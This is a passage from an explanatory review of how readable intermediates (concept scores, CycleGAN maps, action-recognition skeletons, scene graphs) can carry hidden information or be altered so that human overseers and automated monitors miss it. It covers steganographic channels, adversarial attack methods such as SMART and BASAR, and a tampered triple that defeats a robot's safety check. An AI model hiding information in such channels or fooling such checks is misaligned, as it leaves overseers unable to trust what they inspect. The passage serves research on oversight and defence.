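Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head removes the extra bit. The scores 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1, so the head receives the same input for both and accuracy falls back to 50 percent. Rounding only the displayed score doesn't stop the leak and makes it harder to see, because the reader sees "striped: yes" while the head still receives 0.8.

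Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, built a dataset of four clusters of points, one for each combination of concept and label. The concept itself was no help in predicting the label, but a classifier given the concept scores predicted it with 86 percent accuracy. When the scores were rounded, accuracy fell to 50 percent.

### How the extra information gets in

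Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues first drew attention to leakage with the experiments in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct concept list was the same for every image (not a 4, not a 5) and could not help with the task. The head still reached 69 percent accuracy.

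The model was trained sequentially, so the concept predictor never received any information about whether a digit was odd or even. The scores still leaked it because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4", so a 1 and a 6 can get different scores even though neither is a 4. The scores therefore preserved much of the arrangement of the images, which the head could learn to use to tell odd from even. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone was enough to tell odd from even 86 percent of the time.

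Concept scores can carry extra information even when the concepts are meaningless. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by randomly cutting the space of possible images in two. With one random concept, accuracy at telling odd from even was 56 percent using the true yes/no values and 59 percent using the scores. With 100 random concepts, it was 78 percent using the true values and 92 percent using the scores. High accuracy with a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are relevant.

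Joint training leaks more information into the concept scores. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models to grade arthritis from a knee x-ray using one clinical finding at a time, and compared each with a predictor that received the true value of the same finding. The predictors given true values had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 in the grade, while the jointly trained models, which had to estimate the finding from the x-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. The lowest error, 0.44, came from a finding whose true value was among the least useful of the ten (0.80). A joint model using all ten findings did only slightly better, with an error of 0.42.

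The sequential model also did better than the true finding in nine of the ten cases, by 0.02 to 0.09, and the variation between training runs was below 0.01. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' result that sequential training leaks too, though much less. Margeloiu and colleagues, however, thought that sequential training avoided the problem, since its errors were close to those of the true findings.

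Margeloiu and colleagues also used highlighting methods to see which pixels affected each concept score. The score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg color" did not depend on the leg. They caution that highlighting methods may not suit concept models, so the accuracy comparisons are the stronger evidence.

### What leakage does to correction by hand

Leakage does the most practical harm when someone edits the concept scores. Almudévar and colleagues write that the software usually replaces the edited score with a standard value, because there is no record of what the model would have given if it had identified the concept correctly. The standard value is the 95th percentile of past scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

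In the stripes example, those values are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose a reviewer correctly confirms that a photograph with a score of 0.8 has stripes. The software replaces 0.8 with 0.9, and the head changes its answer from a correct no to an incorrect yes. If the reviewer confirmed the entry for every photograph without making a mistake, the head would answer yes whenever there were stripes and no whenever there weren't, and its accuracy would fall from 100 to 50 percent.

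Almudévar and colleagues observed a milder form of this in real models. When they replaced predicted concepts with true ones in standard concept bottleneck models, errors sometimes increased as they made more corrections. Models that rounded the scores, or that limited leakage during training, gained more from corrections. On a dataset of animal photographs where all the models leaked little, corrections helped them all about equally.

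### Measuring it

A leaking score looks normal, so researchers look for heads that do better than the stated concepts should allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the simplest version:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts, 0).

The stripes model has a Λ of 50 percentage points. Λ is easy to interpret, but it can miss leakage in a model that often gets its concepts wrong. Given all ten true findings, Margeloiu and colleagues' predictor had an error of 0.16, far below the ten-finding joint model's 0.42, so the joint model has no surplus by this comparison. It may still leak heavily, because errors in its predicted findings could offset the gain from leakage.

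Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, try to catch such cases by testing the least relevant concepts first. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. Starting with the weakest concept, they train one linear classifier on its true values and another on the model's scores for it. They then add the next weakest concept and train again, until they have used them all. Their measure, LEAK, averages the gaps in favour of the scores and scales the result to a maximum of 100 percent.

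They applied it to a standard model with human concept labels and to four models whose labels came from AI systems trained on pictures and text. Developers use such systems to avoid the cost of human annotation. The tasks were to find a red pill in computer-generated scenes, predict a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other facial attributes, and identify bird species.

| Source of the concept labels | Scenes | Faces | Birds |
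|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 18% | 41% | 10% |
| Yes/no answers from LLaVA | 14% | 99% | 2% |
| Image-text similarity, LaBo model | 81% | 42% | 1% |
| Image-text similarity, LF-CBM model | 64% | 53% | 1% |
| Object detector, VLG-CBM model | 6% | 92% | 2% |

The human-labelled model leaked on the scenes even though it predicted their concepts almost perfectly. As in the smaller stripes example, accurate concept predictions don't rule out leakage. On faces, much of the same model's leakage came from the entries "big lips" and "bald".

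The low LEAK figures for birds are weak evidence that little information leaked. LF-CBM's concept scores agreed poorly with the human labels (0.25, against 0.91 for the human-labelled model), yet it identified species almost as well, so it must have been using the scores for something other than their stated meanings. LEAK barely detects this because it counts only information beyond what the true concepts supply, and a bird's true concepts already supply much of the information about its species. LEAK also uses linear classifiers, so it can understate leakage that only a nonlinear head can use, as in the stripes example.

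Almudévar and colleagues measure leakage using image features missing from the concept list, such as the colour of a wall. They estimate how much of the uncertainty about these features the scores remove beyond what the true concepts do. In a standard concept model, the scores removed 28 percent of the uncertainty about label-related features in MPI3D and 18 percent in Shapes3D, two sets of rendered images. They also removed 7 and 21 percent, respectively, of the uncertainty about a feature unrelated to the label, which the model did not need to keep. On bird images, the concept model and an ordinary network trained without concepts both leaked 3.8 percent. These results support their claim that standard training never limits what a score may contain.

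### Ways to reduce it

Rounding each concept score to one of two values can make hidden information easier to detect. The concept determines which value is correct, so the model can use the score to pass on other information only by making it false, which a reader can check against the image.

Developers still prefer unrounded scores because they make outputs more accurate. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* explains that models whose heads learn from true concept values can be less accurate than networks with no concept layer, and that the most accurate concept models feed probabilities to the head. Part of that gain is legitimate, since a score of 0.6 can indicate that a concept is hard to make out.

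Lockhart and colleagues tried to preserve this uncertainty about the concept while removing the leaked information. They ran the concept predictor many times with different neurons switched off at random, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, then rounded each result and averaged them. On the four clusters, accuracy stayed at 50 percent, so the leak was gone. In another dataset, the concept was ambiguous for every example with one of the two labels, so uncertainty about the concept helped predict the label. Accuracy there was 52 percent with plain rounding and 95 percent with averaging the rounded results. Rounding before averaging matters, because averaging the unrounded scores left accuracy on the four clusters at 84 percent.

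This second dataset also exposes a weakness in the formal definition. The true concept carries almost no information about the label, while the model's uncertainty carries a lot, so I(Ĉ;Y) exceeds I(C;Y). The definition counts that uncertainty as task leakage, even though the score means what a reader would take it to mean. A nonzero measurement therefore needs a closer look before anyone treats it as a fault.

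Removing correlations between the scores does not keep hidden information out of them. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that does this and could still predict each concept from the parts of the representation assigned to other concepts. Two quantities can have little or no correlation and still share a lot of information. In the stripes example, the score completely determines the answer, yet their correlation is 0.14.

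Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for each concept score's distance from a fixed target, with one target for "present" and another for "absent". They also add random noise to the scores. The penalty pulls the scores of all images that show a concept towards the same value, which erases the differences that could carry other information. This reduces I(Z;X|C), the information about the image that a score holds beyond its concept. The table gives the remaining leakage about label-related features and the accuracy of the output, both in percent.

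| Training | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | Shapes3D leakage | Shapes3D accuracy | Bird leakage | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept model | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The collapse in accuracy on the rendered images is expected. The experimenters deliberately left out concepts needed for the task, so the standard model's near-perfect accuracy came from information outside its concept list. On birds, where the list was more informative about the label, the strong penalty lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

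With the weak penalty, measured leakage on Shapes3D was only 2.5 percent, but the concept scores apparently still contained the answer. Accuracy was 100 percent, while the result with the strong penalty suggests that the concepts alone support only about 30 percent. The leakage measure did not detect this because it tests for particular features of the scene and not for the answer itself, so a developer who relied on it would have stopped too early.

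Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict which concepts each output can depend on directly. In their clothing example, the output "T-shirt" can depend directly on the concept "tops" but not on "goods", a concept that excludes clothes. This prevents the head from using an irrelevant score, as it did with "is a 4". The restriction is less effective against extra information in a permitted score, since "tops" could still encode which kind of top the picture shows.

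### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the assumption behind all these remedies, that leakage is a defect. Concept lists are expensive to make and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need, so most real lists are incomplete. *Measuring What Matters* notes that it is unclear whether the lists for widely used datasets are complete. If a list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't use some of the useful evidence in the image, so a developer who insists on pure concepts may end up with a model too inaccurate to use.

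Mahinpei and colleagues had already shown that an incomplete concept list strongly encourages leakage. Their model had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but its list covered only the first two. Knowing whether those two are positive allows 75 percent accuracy, because they determine the answer half the time and guessing is right in half of the remaining cases. Jointly trained models exceeded 90 percent when training put little weight on concept errors, because the scores for the two listed concepts also contained information about the third number.

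Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the extra information makes up for what the concept list lacks and is separate from the part of the representation that a user overwrites when correcting a concept. Corrections then leave the extra information intact. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the output error after all the concepts have been replaced by their true values. This trains the head to use corrected concepts together with the other information it receives.

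In the main test, the bird model had 22 of the usual 112 named concepts, plus 500 unnamed numbers that could encode any information. It identified 73.3 percent of the birds, against 47.6 percent for a model whose head had learned only from the 22 true concepts. Its concept predictions were almost as good, and it benefited more from corrections. Without the extra loss term, large models of this kind hardly responded to corrections. Earlier claims that leakage must ruin manual correction were therefore too strong.

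The claim that such a model is just as interpretable is harder to accept, because the 26-point gain in accuracy shows that the unnamed numbers often decide the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and found that the two models shared 4.3 of them on average, about as many as two training runs of the simpler model. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, so a reader of the 22 concepts sees the same main reasons in both models even though, in one of them, those reasons often aren't enough to produce the output.

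Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list can't fully explain a prediction in any model, leaky or not. This conflates why a bird is a crow with why the model predicted crow, and an overseer needs to separate the two. An incomplete list can't fully explain why the bird is a crow, but if the head receives only the list, the list fully explains the prediction, even when it is wrong. The leaky model gains accuracy but loses this full explanation of its predictions.

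A successful correction shows that the head uses the corrected entry, but it doesn't show what else the head uses. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a network with the new loss term but without rewarding it for predicting concepts. Users could still "correct" 22 of its neurons and improve its answers, although other information reached the output freely.

The paper concedes that leaky models give only partial explanations. It also accepts as legitimate the worry that leaked information could include shortcuts, such as a background that happens to appear with one species, and doesn't try to refute it. For a birdwatching app, 26 more points of accuracy with a partial explanation is clearly the better option. But if a hospital uses an x-ray program's list to check that the grade rests on clinical findings, the unnamed numbers bypass that check, and an auditor would have to know how much they contribute.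 Kalampalikis and colleagues also allow a side-channel for missing information, but they penalise its use and propose a way to measure how far predictions depend on it. Their design seems more suitable when the purpose is oversight.

### Photographs hidden in street maps

Training can also hide information when the readable intermediate is a picture. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained two networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. (Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and the other, G, turned maps into photographs.

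Two demands shaped the training. Further networks, called discriminators, learned to tell generated images from real ones, and F and G had to produce images that passed. The second demand was a *cycle-consistency loss*:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph and y is a map. The first term penalises any difference between a photograph and the version that comes back after translation into a map. The designers of CycleGAN hoped that this would make the map record what was in the photograph, with a building drawn as a building.

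But a street map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. Many different photographs fit the same map, so the visible map doesn't contain enough information to restore the original. The loss still rewarded exact restoration, and the discriminators only required the map to look like a map. F learned to meet both requirements by writing the missing details into the map as a faint pattern that G could read.

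The reconstructions revealed the hidden information because they were too accurate. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the reconstruction had the dots in exactly the right places. The 69 percent accuracy from "not a 4, not a 5" is the same kind of clue, since in both cases the output contains more information than the visible intermediate could have supplied.

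Chu and colleagues then looked for the pattern itself. When they amplified local contrast, areas of the generated map that had seemed blank were full of fine variation, which a real map treated the same way did not show. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any stronger noise did, and compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually across the image had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the fine pattern, not in the streets and buildings that a person would read.

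The hidden channel also made G vulnerable to outside attackers. Chu and colleagues could make an imperceptible change to almost any map that caused G to produce an aerial photograph of their choice. The change needed became smaller as training went on. They conclude that G was learning to respond to ever fainter signals because this helped it recover the photographs, and that this sensitivity made it easier to attack.

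They proposed giving each map a fourth image channel, besides the usual three for colour, to hold the extra detail and keep it out of the visible map. They did not test the idea in that paper. Mahinpei and colleagues' later experiment with the three numbers gives some reason to doubt it. When they added an unlabelled score to hold the missing concept, it did not reliably do so, and the named scores kept leaking information. An extra channel or score probably needs to be combined with a penalty for putting extra information in the readable part, like the one that Almudévar and colleagues apply to concept scores.

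*Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a scheme that exploits this flaw, using CycleGAN to hide images on purpose and treating the translated picture as a kind of encrypted copy of the original. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) still cites the maps as an example of a system that met its training objective without learning the translation its designers wanted. Chu and colleagues advised caution with any loss that trains one network to produce input for another, because the two can come to rely on signals that people don't notice.

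## Altered skeletons that people find natural and classifiers misread

Like the generated maps, the moving stick figures, or skeletons, used in action recognition can hold detail too fine for a person to see. The classifier that names the action receives the exact position of every joint, so an attacker can change its answer by shifting the joints slightly, while a viewer still sees the same action, such as waving. Researchers have tested such altered skeletons on dozens of viewers, whereas Lai and colleagues had only three judges for their altered concept lists.

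### From video to action label

A *pose estimator* locates a person's joints in every frame of a video. The system's head, an action classifier, receives only the sequence of joint positions and outputs a label, such as "hopping". Some systems instead record the joints directly, with a depth camera or markers on the body. The 25-joint skeleton common in this research has three coordinates per joint, so each frame consists of 75 numbers.

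Skeletons leave out the lighting and background details that can confuse a classifier working on raw video. *Bones of Contention* (2025) adds that skeletons protect privacy and take up less storage, and that client devices typically send them to a cloud server for classification. Anyone who can tamper with the data in transit could alter the skeleton without touching the video. Directly altering the intermediate representation is therefore more realistic for skeletons than for concept scores, which normally stay inside one program.

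A person who has the video can check whether the joints are in the right places. With only the skeleton, they can still check whether it moves like a human and whether its movement fits the label.

### Attacks through the video

An attacker who controls only the video has to corrupt the skeleton through the pose estimator. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (Mroczek and Kepski, 2026) tests a black-box attack of this kind, which uses only the joint positions that the estimator returns. At each of 15 steps, the attack tries 30 variations of the noise added to a frame and keeps the one that moves the joints furthest from their original estimates. It then starts the next frame from the resulting noise.

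To compare two poses, they average the following quantity over the visible joints:

exp(−d² / 2s²κ²),

where d is the distance between a joint's two positions, s is the person's size in the image and κ is a tolerance for that type of joint. Identical poses score 1, and very different ones score close to 0.

They ran the attack on sports videos with four pose estimators and passed the skeletons to one action classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

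| Pose estimator | Original video | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 72.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.3 |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.8 | 72.5 | 69.9 |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.7 | 65.3 | 57.9 |

The attack lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points, but random noise with the same budget accounts for much of the loss for the two YOLO models, including 4.3 of the 6.9 points for YOLO-Pose M. The attack worked best on videos that the estimator already handled badly. With ResNet-50, videos whose label changed had an average pose score of 0.62 before the attack, compared with 0.76 for the rest.

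Some of the damage would be easy to see. With ResNet-50, the system lost track of the person 16.3 times per video, up from 4.9, and a viewer would notice the stick figure disappearing. Mroczek and Kepski describe the noise as visually limited but did not test it on viewers. The altered frames scored about 0.7 on a standard measure of image similarity, where identical images score 1, so the noise may well be visible next to the original.

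Older results disagree about how fragile pose estimators are. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) found them more robust than image classifiers, and single-step attacks had surprisingly little effect. The survey *Vision-Based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning* (2023) cites an attack that cut one estimator's share of correctly placed joints from 89.4 to 0.57 percent. It also reports that hips, knees and ankles are easier to displace than the head and neck. How fragile an estimator appears probably depends heavily on the strength of the attack.

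### Why small changes can look wrong

Most attacks on action recognition change the skeleton itself. Small changes to some of an image's thousands of pixels may go unnoticed, but a skeleton has so few numbers that viewers easily notice a small change to one joint or one frame, as *SMART* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) explains.

Suppose an attacker moves a wrist by 1 cm in a single frame of a video with 30 frames per second. If the shift is along a 25 cm forearm, the forearm becomes 4 percent longer and then shrinks back. The effect on acceleration is more dramatic. Software estimates a joint's acceleration from three neighbouring frames:

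acceleration = (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time between frames)².

Moving the wrist by 1 cm in a single frame changes its acceleration by 18 metres per second squared, almost twice the acceleration of gravity, and the viewer sees the wrist twitch. If the wrist instead sways by 1 cm either way over two seconds, its acceleration changes by at most 0.1 metres per second squared, and the movement looks smooth.

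The size of a change to a skeleton is a poor guide to whether people will notice it. An attacker who wants the change to go unnoticed has to spread it over many joints and frames.

### Keeping the motion natural

SMART, the attack that Wang and colleagues proposed, builds this into its objective. They published it in 2019 and extended the experiments in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021). The attacker has full access to the classifier and adjusts the motion in up to 300 steps to reduce

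0.4 × classification loss + 0.6 × perceptual loss.

The classification loss falls as the classifier moves away from the true label. The perceptual loss measures how far the altered motion departs from the original:

0.7 × bone-length change + 0.3 × (0.6 × position change + 0.4 × acceleration change).

The acceleration term keeps the original rhythm of the movement. Smoothing the motion would also remove jitter, but it would flatten jumps. The 2019 version also gives the spine twice the weight of other joints, because viewers notice a shaking torso more than a shaking hand.

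When any wrong label would do, SMART succeeded on 97 to 99 percent of motions, averaged over five classifiers on each of three datasets. When it had to produce a false label that the experimenters chose at random, the averages were 72 to 90 percent. The classifiers sometimes confused very different actions, such as standing up and putting on a shoe.

BASAR, by Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), needs only the label that the classifier returns. It starts from a different motion that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original in three repeated steps:

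1. It takes a small random step sideways, to avoid getting stuck.
2. It takes a step straight towards the original motion, and shortens the step if the classifier returns the true label.
3. It replaces unnatural poses with nearby ones that have the original bone lengths and no impossible joint angles, and keeps the accelerations close to those of the original.

BASAR succeeded on every motion in every test, but this is weak evidence by itself because the search begins with a wrong label and rejects any step that would lose it. The attack is better judged by how close the altered motion gets to the original and whether it looks natural. Diao and colleagues call an altered motion natural if every frame respects the limits on bones and joints, and they conclude that such motions are rather common. On HDM05, a set of laboratory recordings of five actors, 99.6 percent of the altered motions met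 this standard when the attack targeted the classifier ST-GCN, compared with 61 percent for SGN and 0.1 percent for MS-G3D. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the classifier under attack.

BASAR also needs many queries. It sent ST-GCN and MS-G3D between about 3,600 and 14,600 per motion, even when any wrong label counted as success. *Bones of Contention* criticises earlier black-box attacks for needing so many queries and proposes a search that needs fewer. It also describes an attack that leaves the main figure unchanged and replaces skeletons unrelated to the action, which a viewer watching the main figure might not check.

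SMART and BASAR both compare the altered motion with a single original. In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this isn't enough, because most small departures from a natural motion are unnatural. They use a diffusion model, a network that learns what natural motions look like by learning to remove noise from them. At each step, the attack adds noise to both the original and the altered motion, then compares how the model would clean up the original as an example of the true class and the altered motion as an example of a false class. The difference determines the next change, so the model's whole set of training motions shapes the result.

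The attack succeeded against all four classifiers on every motion tested from 100STYLE, a clean set of motion-capture recordings in 100 styles of movement. On the researchers' own measure of unnatural movement, which tracks abrupt changes in the joints' motion, it averaged 16, compared with 111 for SMART. This advantage almost disappeared on NTU60, a noisier dataset from a depth camera, where all the attacks scored between 396 and 413.

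### What viewers saw

Wang and colleagues devised three tests for viewers. In *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in full how they adapted the tests for BASAR. The SMART study had 41 viewers aged 18 to 37. Its 2019 version reported 37 viewers but identical main results. The BASAR study had 50 viewers aged 20 to 54, mostly men under 30. About a quarter of them had research experience in action recognition or adversarial attacks, but this made no obvious difference to their answers.

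| Test | Question | SMART | BASAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceitfulness | Which label fits the altered motion, the true one or the classifier's false one? | 100 trials; 93% chose the true label | 45 trials; 80% chose the true label |
| Naturalness | Which of two altered motions looks more natural? | 100 trials; viewers preferred the full perceptual loss | 60 trials; 85% preferred the version with corrected poses |
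| Indistinguishability | Does the second motion differ from the original? | 100 trials; 82% of altered motions passed as unchanged | 40 trials; 90% passed as unchanged |

For **deceitfulness**, each viewer watched a six-second clip and then chose between the two labels with no time limit. A high score means that the attack deceived the classifier without changing what people saw. Guesses are right half the time, so the raw percentages overstate how often viewers recognised the action. If those who couldn't tell guessed evenly, a score of 93 percent means that viewers did so in about 87 percent of trials, and 80 percent means about 59. Neither study reports how often viewers chose the true label for the same motions before the attack, so some errors may come from confusing labels rather than the attack.

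To test **naturalness**, the SMART study showed viewers two altered versions of a motion side by side, twice, and let them answer that they couldn't tell. Viewers liked the full perceptual loss best, followed by position plus acceleration, position alone, and position plus bone length. Controlling acceleration apparently mattered more than controlling bone length alone. Where viewers preferred SMART to the position-only version, Wang and colleagues found that SMART had generally moved the joints further. Under a perturbation budget based on distance, the less natural version would have counted as stealthier.

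No trial in this test included an unaltered motion, so the results show which attack looks better but not whether any of them looks as natural as a real person.

**Indistinguishability** is a stricter test. The viewer sees a motion on the left, knows it is the original, and has to decide whether the motion on the right is different. In some trials, the right-hand motion is also the original. To screen out careless viewers, both studies excluded anyone who got fewer than 80 percent of these trials right.

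This screening removes people who often report differences that aren't there, but not someone who answers "same" every time, because that person gets all the unaltered pairs right. Such a viewer would also answer "same" for every altered motion, so the reported figures could be too high.

How often altered motions pass as unchanged also depends on the classifier. In another comparison on HDM05, 90 percent of SMART's altered motions against ST-GCN passed, but only 42 percent of those against HRNN, an older recurrent network. The BASAR test left out SGN, the classifier that needed the largest changes. In that test, 95 percent of altered motions that stayed within the limits on bones and joints passed, compared with 85 percent of those that didn't.

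Chang and colleagues mixed original and altered motions of the same class and asked volunteers to pick those most likely to have been attacked. The volunteers found motions altered by the researchers' own method the hardest to identify, but the paper does not state how many people took part.

### When a person can catch the error

The deceitfulness results suggest that an altered skeleton still shows most viewers the true action, whereas a false concept list usually agrees with the wrong answer. A person who watches the stick figure hop and reads the label "sitting down" can catch the error without seeing the original video, but an automated monitor that trusts the classifier's label would miss it.

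A real overseer, however, has a harder job than the viewers did. The viewers were asked to choose between two labels, one of which was correct. Someone reviewing a system's output sees only one label, and may accept "jumping" for a hop without thinking of the alternative.

This is close to what went wrong in the SMART study. Among the motions for which viewers chose the false label, Wang and colleagues found pairs of similar actions. When the attack changed "hopping" to "jumping", some viewers also chose "jumping". Some also confused waving one hand with throwing a ball, and one kind of walking with another. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute these errors to ambiguity in the original recordings and labels, but that doesn't help an overseer, because an attacker can exploit the same ambiguity by picking a label close to the true one. Some close labels have very different consequences,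 such as whether a care home resident has lain down or fallen.

SGN receives the type of each joint as well as its position, and BASAR had to change motions much more before SGN mislabelled them. Viewers chose the true label for only 67 percent of these motions, compared with 88 percent for ST-GCN. Allowing for guessing, they recognised the true action in about 35 percent of the SGN trials. Diao and colleagues note that many of these motions look natural and would probably fool people who saw them alone, though not next to the original. When an attack on a sturdier classifier succeeds, the altered skeleton is more likely to mislead people as well.

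The newest attack, by Chang and colleagues, may go further, because it deliberately moves the motion towards natural examples of another class. They did not ask viewers which action or style the result showed. In one test, the attack ran to the end without consulting the classifier and still succeeded 97 percent of the time. Perhaps the altered motion had come to resemble the other class. If so, the classifier's label would fit the skeleton but not the person in the video, and a viewer would need the video to notice the mismatch. A deceitfulness test would settle whether the altered motion does resemble the other class.

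Both sets of viewer tests used attacks that succeed with any wrong label, which tend to need smaller changes than attacks that must produce a chosen label. For ST-GCN on HDM05, BASAR's average change in joint position was 0.13 when any wrong label counted and 4.97 when the experimenters chose the label. It is unknown how well people recognise the true action after the larger changes.

Finally, the viewers saw only clean recordings. Wang and colleagues excluded NTU60 and Kinetics, a collection of YouTube videos, because the original skeletons already jitter and lose track of joints. Diao and colleagues did the same after a preliminary study in which people struggled to tell whether such motions had been attacked. Clean data makes the test stricter for an attack, since any disturbance stands out, but easier for an overseer. Skeletons from ordinary cameras are often noisy, so a viewer can't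 treat jitter as a sign of tampering and may find the action itself harder to recognise. The 93 percent is probably an optimistic estimate for a security camera.

### Using a second classifier as a check

Most systems handle too many videos for people to watch every skeleton. A system can instead run two classifiers and have a person review the skeleton when they disagree. This works only if an attack on one classifier usually fails against the other.

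SMART's results vary widely. Wang and colleagues altered NTU60 motions to attack a classifier called 2s-AGCN, then tested them on four others. The motions succeeded against three of them about 98 percent of the time, but against MS-G3D only 3 percent of the time. Diao and colleagues later found that motions made with HRNN succeeded against MS-G3D 99 percent of the time. A classifier that looks safe against attacks from one source may therefore be vulnerable to attacks from another.

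*TASAR* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced the poor transfer to how sharply the classifiers' loss changes. The loss changes much more sharply in models trained on skeletons than in models trained on images, so a change that works against one model may have no effect on another. The paper's attack, also called TASAR, adds small extra layers to the attacker's own model and averages over many versions of them, which smooths the loss and makes the attack less specific to that model.

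Chang and colleagues compared the methods on 100STYLE without letting any of them query the target classifier. On average, SMART succeeded 42 percent of the time, TASAR 46 percent and their own 2026 attack 97 percent. Two classifiers would often label a motion altered by SMART or TASAR differently, which would alert the overseer. Using two classifiers would protect much less against the 2026 attack, particularly if it made both give the same false label.

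### Defences

Diao and colleagues' 2022 defence is a form of adversarial training that combines ordinary motions with two kinds of altered ones: natural ones, which respect the limits on bones and joints, and unnatural ones, which don't. The researchers expected the natural ones to improve accuracy and the unnatural ones to help the classifier resist attacks. The table shows percentage accuracy on HDM05 before and after a 200-step SMART attack.

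| Classifier | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 87.2 | 0.6 | 91.0 | 62.3 |
| MS-G3D | 94.4 | 1.5 | 93.8 | 84.8 |
| SGN | 94.1 | 22.6 | 93.9 | 48.4 |
| FR-HEAD | 93.4 | 4.9 | 93.2 | 75.9 |

This defence barely lowers ordinary accuracy, unlike Sinha and colleagues' defence for bird concepts. Its training examples came from a shorter SMART attack, which could make the test too easy, but results were similar with a different attack, CIASA. TRADES, an established defence from image recognition, protected ST-GCN slightly better (65.8 percent) but lowered its ordinary accuracy to 85.8 percent.

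Diao and colleagues also tried adapting the attack to the defence by averaging the gradients from several randomly varied motions. This lowered accuracy under attack by only about 1 point for MS-G3D and 2 for SGN. The figure they give for ST-GCN is probably a copying error, because it is the same as the one for SGN and doesn't fit the 0.4-point drop beside it.

With a second version of the defence, trained on BASAR's motions, ST-GCN's accuracy is 47.5 percent under a 50-step SMART attack and 92.6 percent under a 200-step one, which is higher than its 91.2 percent with no attack. A longer attack should not be so much weaker, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

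*Randomized smoothing* classifies many copies of a motion with random noise added and takes the most common answer. Chang and colleagues used it in all their experiments. Against one classifier, SMART succeeded only 43 percent of the time. When they adapted SMART to average over the random noise, its success rate rose to 81 percent, though the altered motions became much jerkier. Their own attack succeeded every time without adaptation. They did not test their own attack against adversarially trained classifiers, so it is not known whether the 2022 defence would withstand the 2026 attack.

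## Scene graphs with plausible but false relations

A scene graph describes a picture as a list of triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "person, riding, bicycle". A false triple has the same form as a true one, so readers have less to judge it by than viewers of an altered skeleton, who can watch it move.

### From photograph to triples

*Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) defines a scene graph as a set of boxes around objects, a label for each box, and a set of labelled relations between pairs of boxes. In many generators, a detector draws the boxes, a classifier labels their contents, and a third component then scores the possible relations for every ordered pair, including "no relation". Ten objects make 90 ordered pairs, so the generator ranks its subject-relation-object triples by confidence and keeps only the highest-ranked ones.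 Mistakes in early steps carry into later ones. In one of Zellers and colleagues' examples, the detector missed a house, so the graph also lost five relations.

Most scene graph research uses Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 annotated photographs, usually cut down to 150 object labels and 50 relations. The annotators didn't label the relations between most pairs of objects, so researchers usually measure recall, the share of annotated triples that appear among the generator's top K. A generator can add false triples without lowering its recall, as long as the annotated ones stay in the top K.

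Programs use scene graphs to caption images, answer questions about them and guide robots. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes a safety program that reads a text version of the robot's scene graph and uses it to derive rules about what the robot must not do. If the graph puts a person in the wrong place, those rules could protect the wrong spot.

### One changed triple

Suppose a photograph shows a parked car facing the camera, with a child standing behind it. The generator produces four triples: "car, on, road", "child, behind, car", "child, holding, ball" and "tree, near, road". Before the car reverses, a program searches the graph for anyone behind the car, finds the child and blocks the move.

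If "behind" becomes "in front of", the program finds nobody behind the car and lets it reverse. The four triples still describe an ordinary street and don't contradict each other, so a person who sees only the graph has no reason to object.

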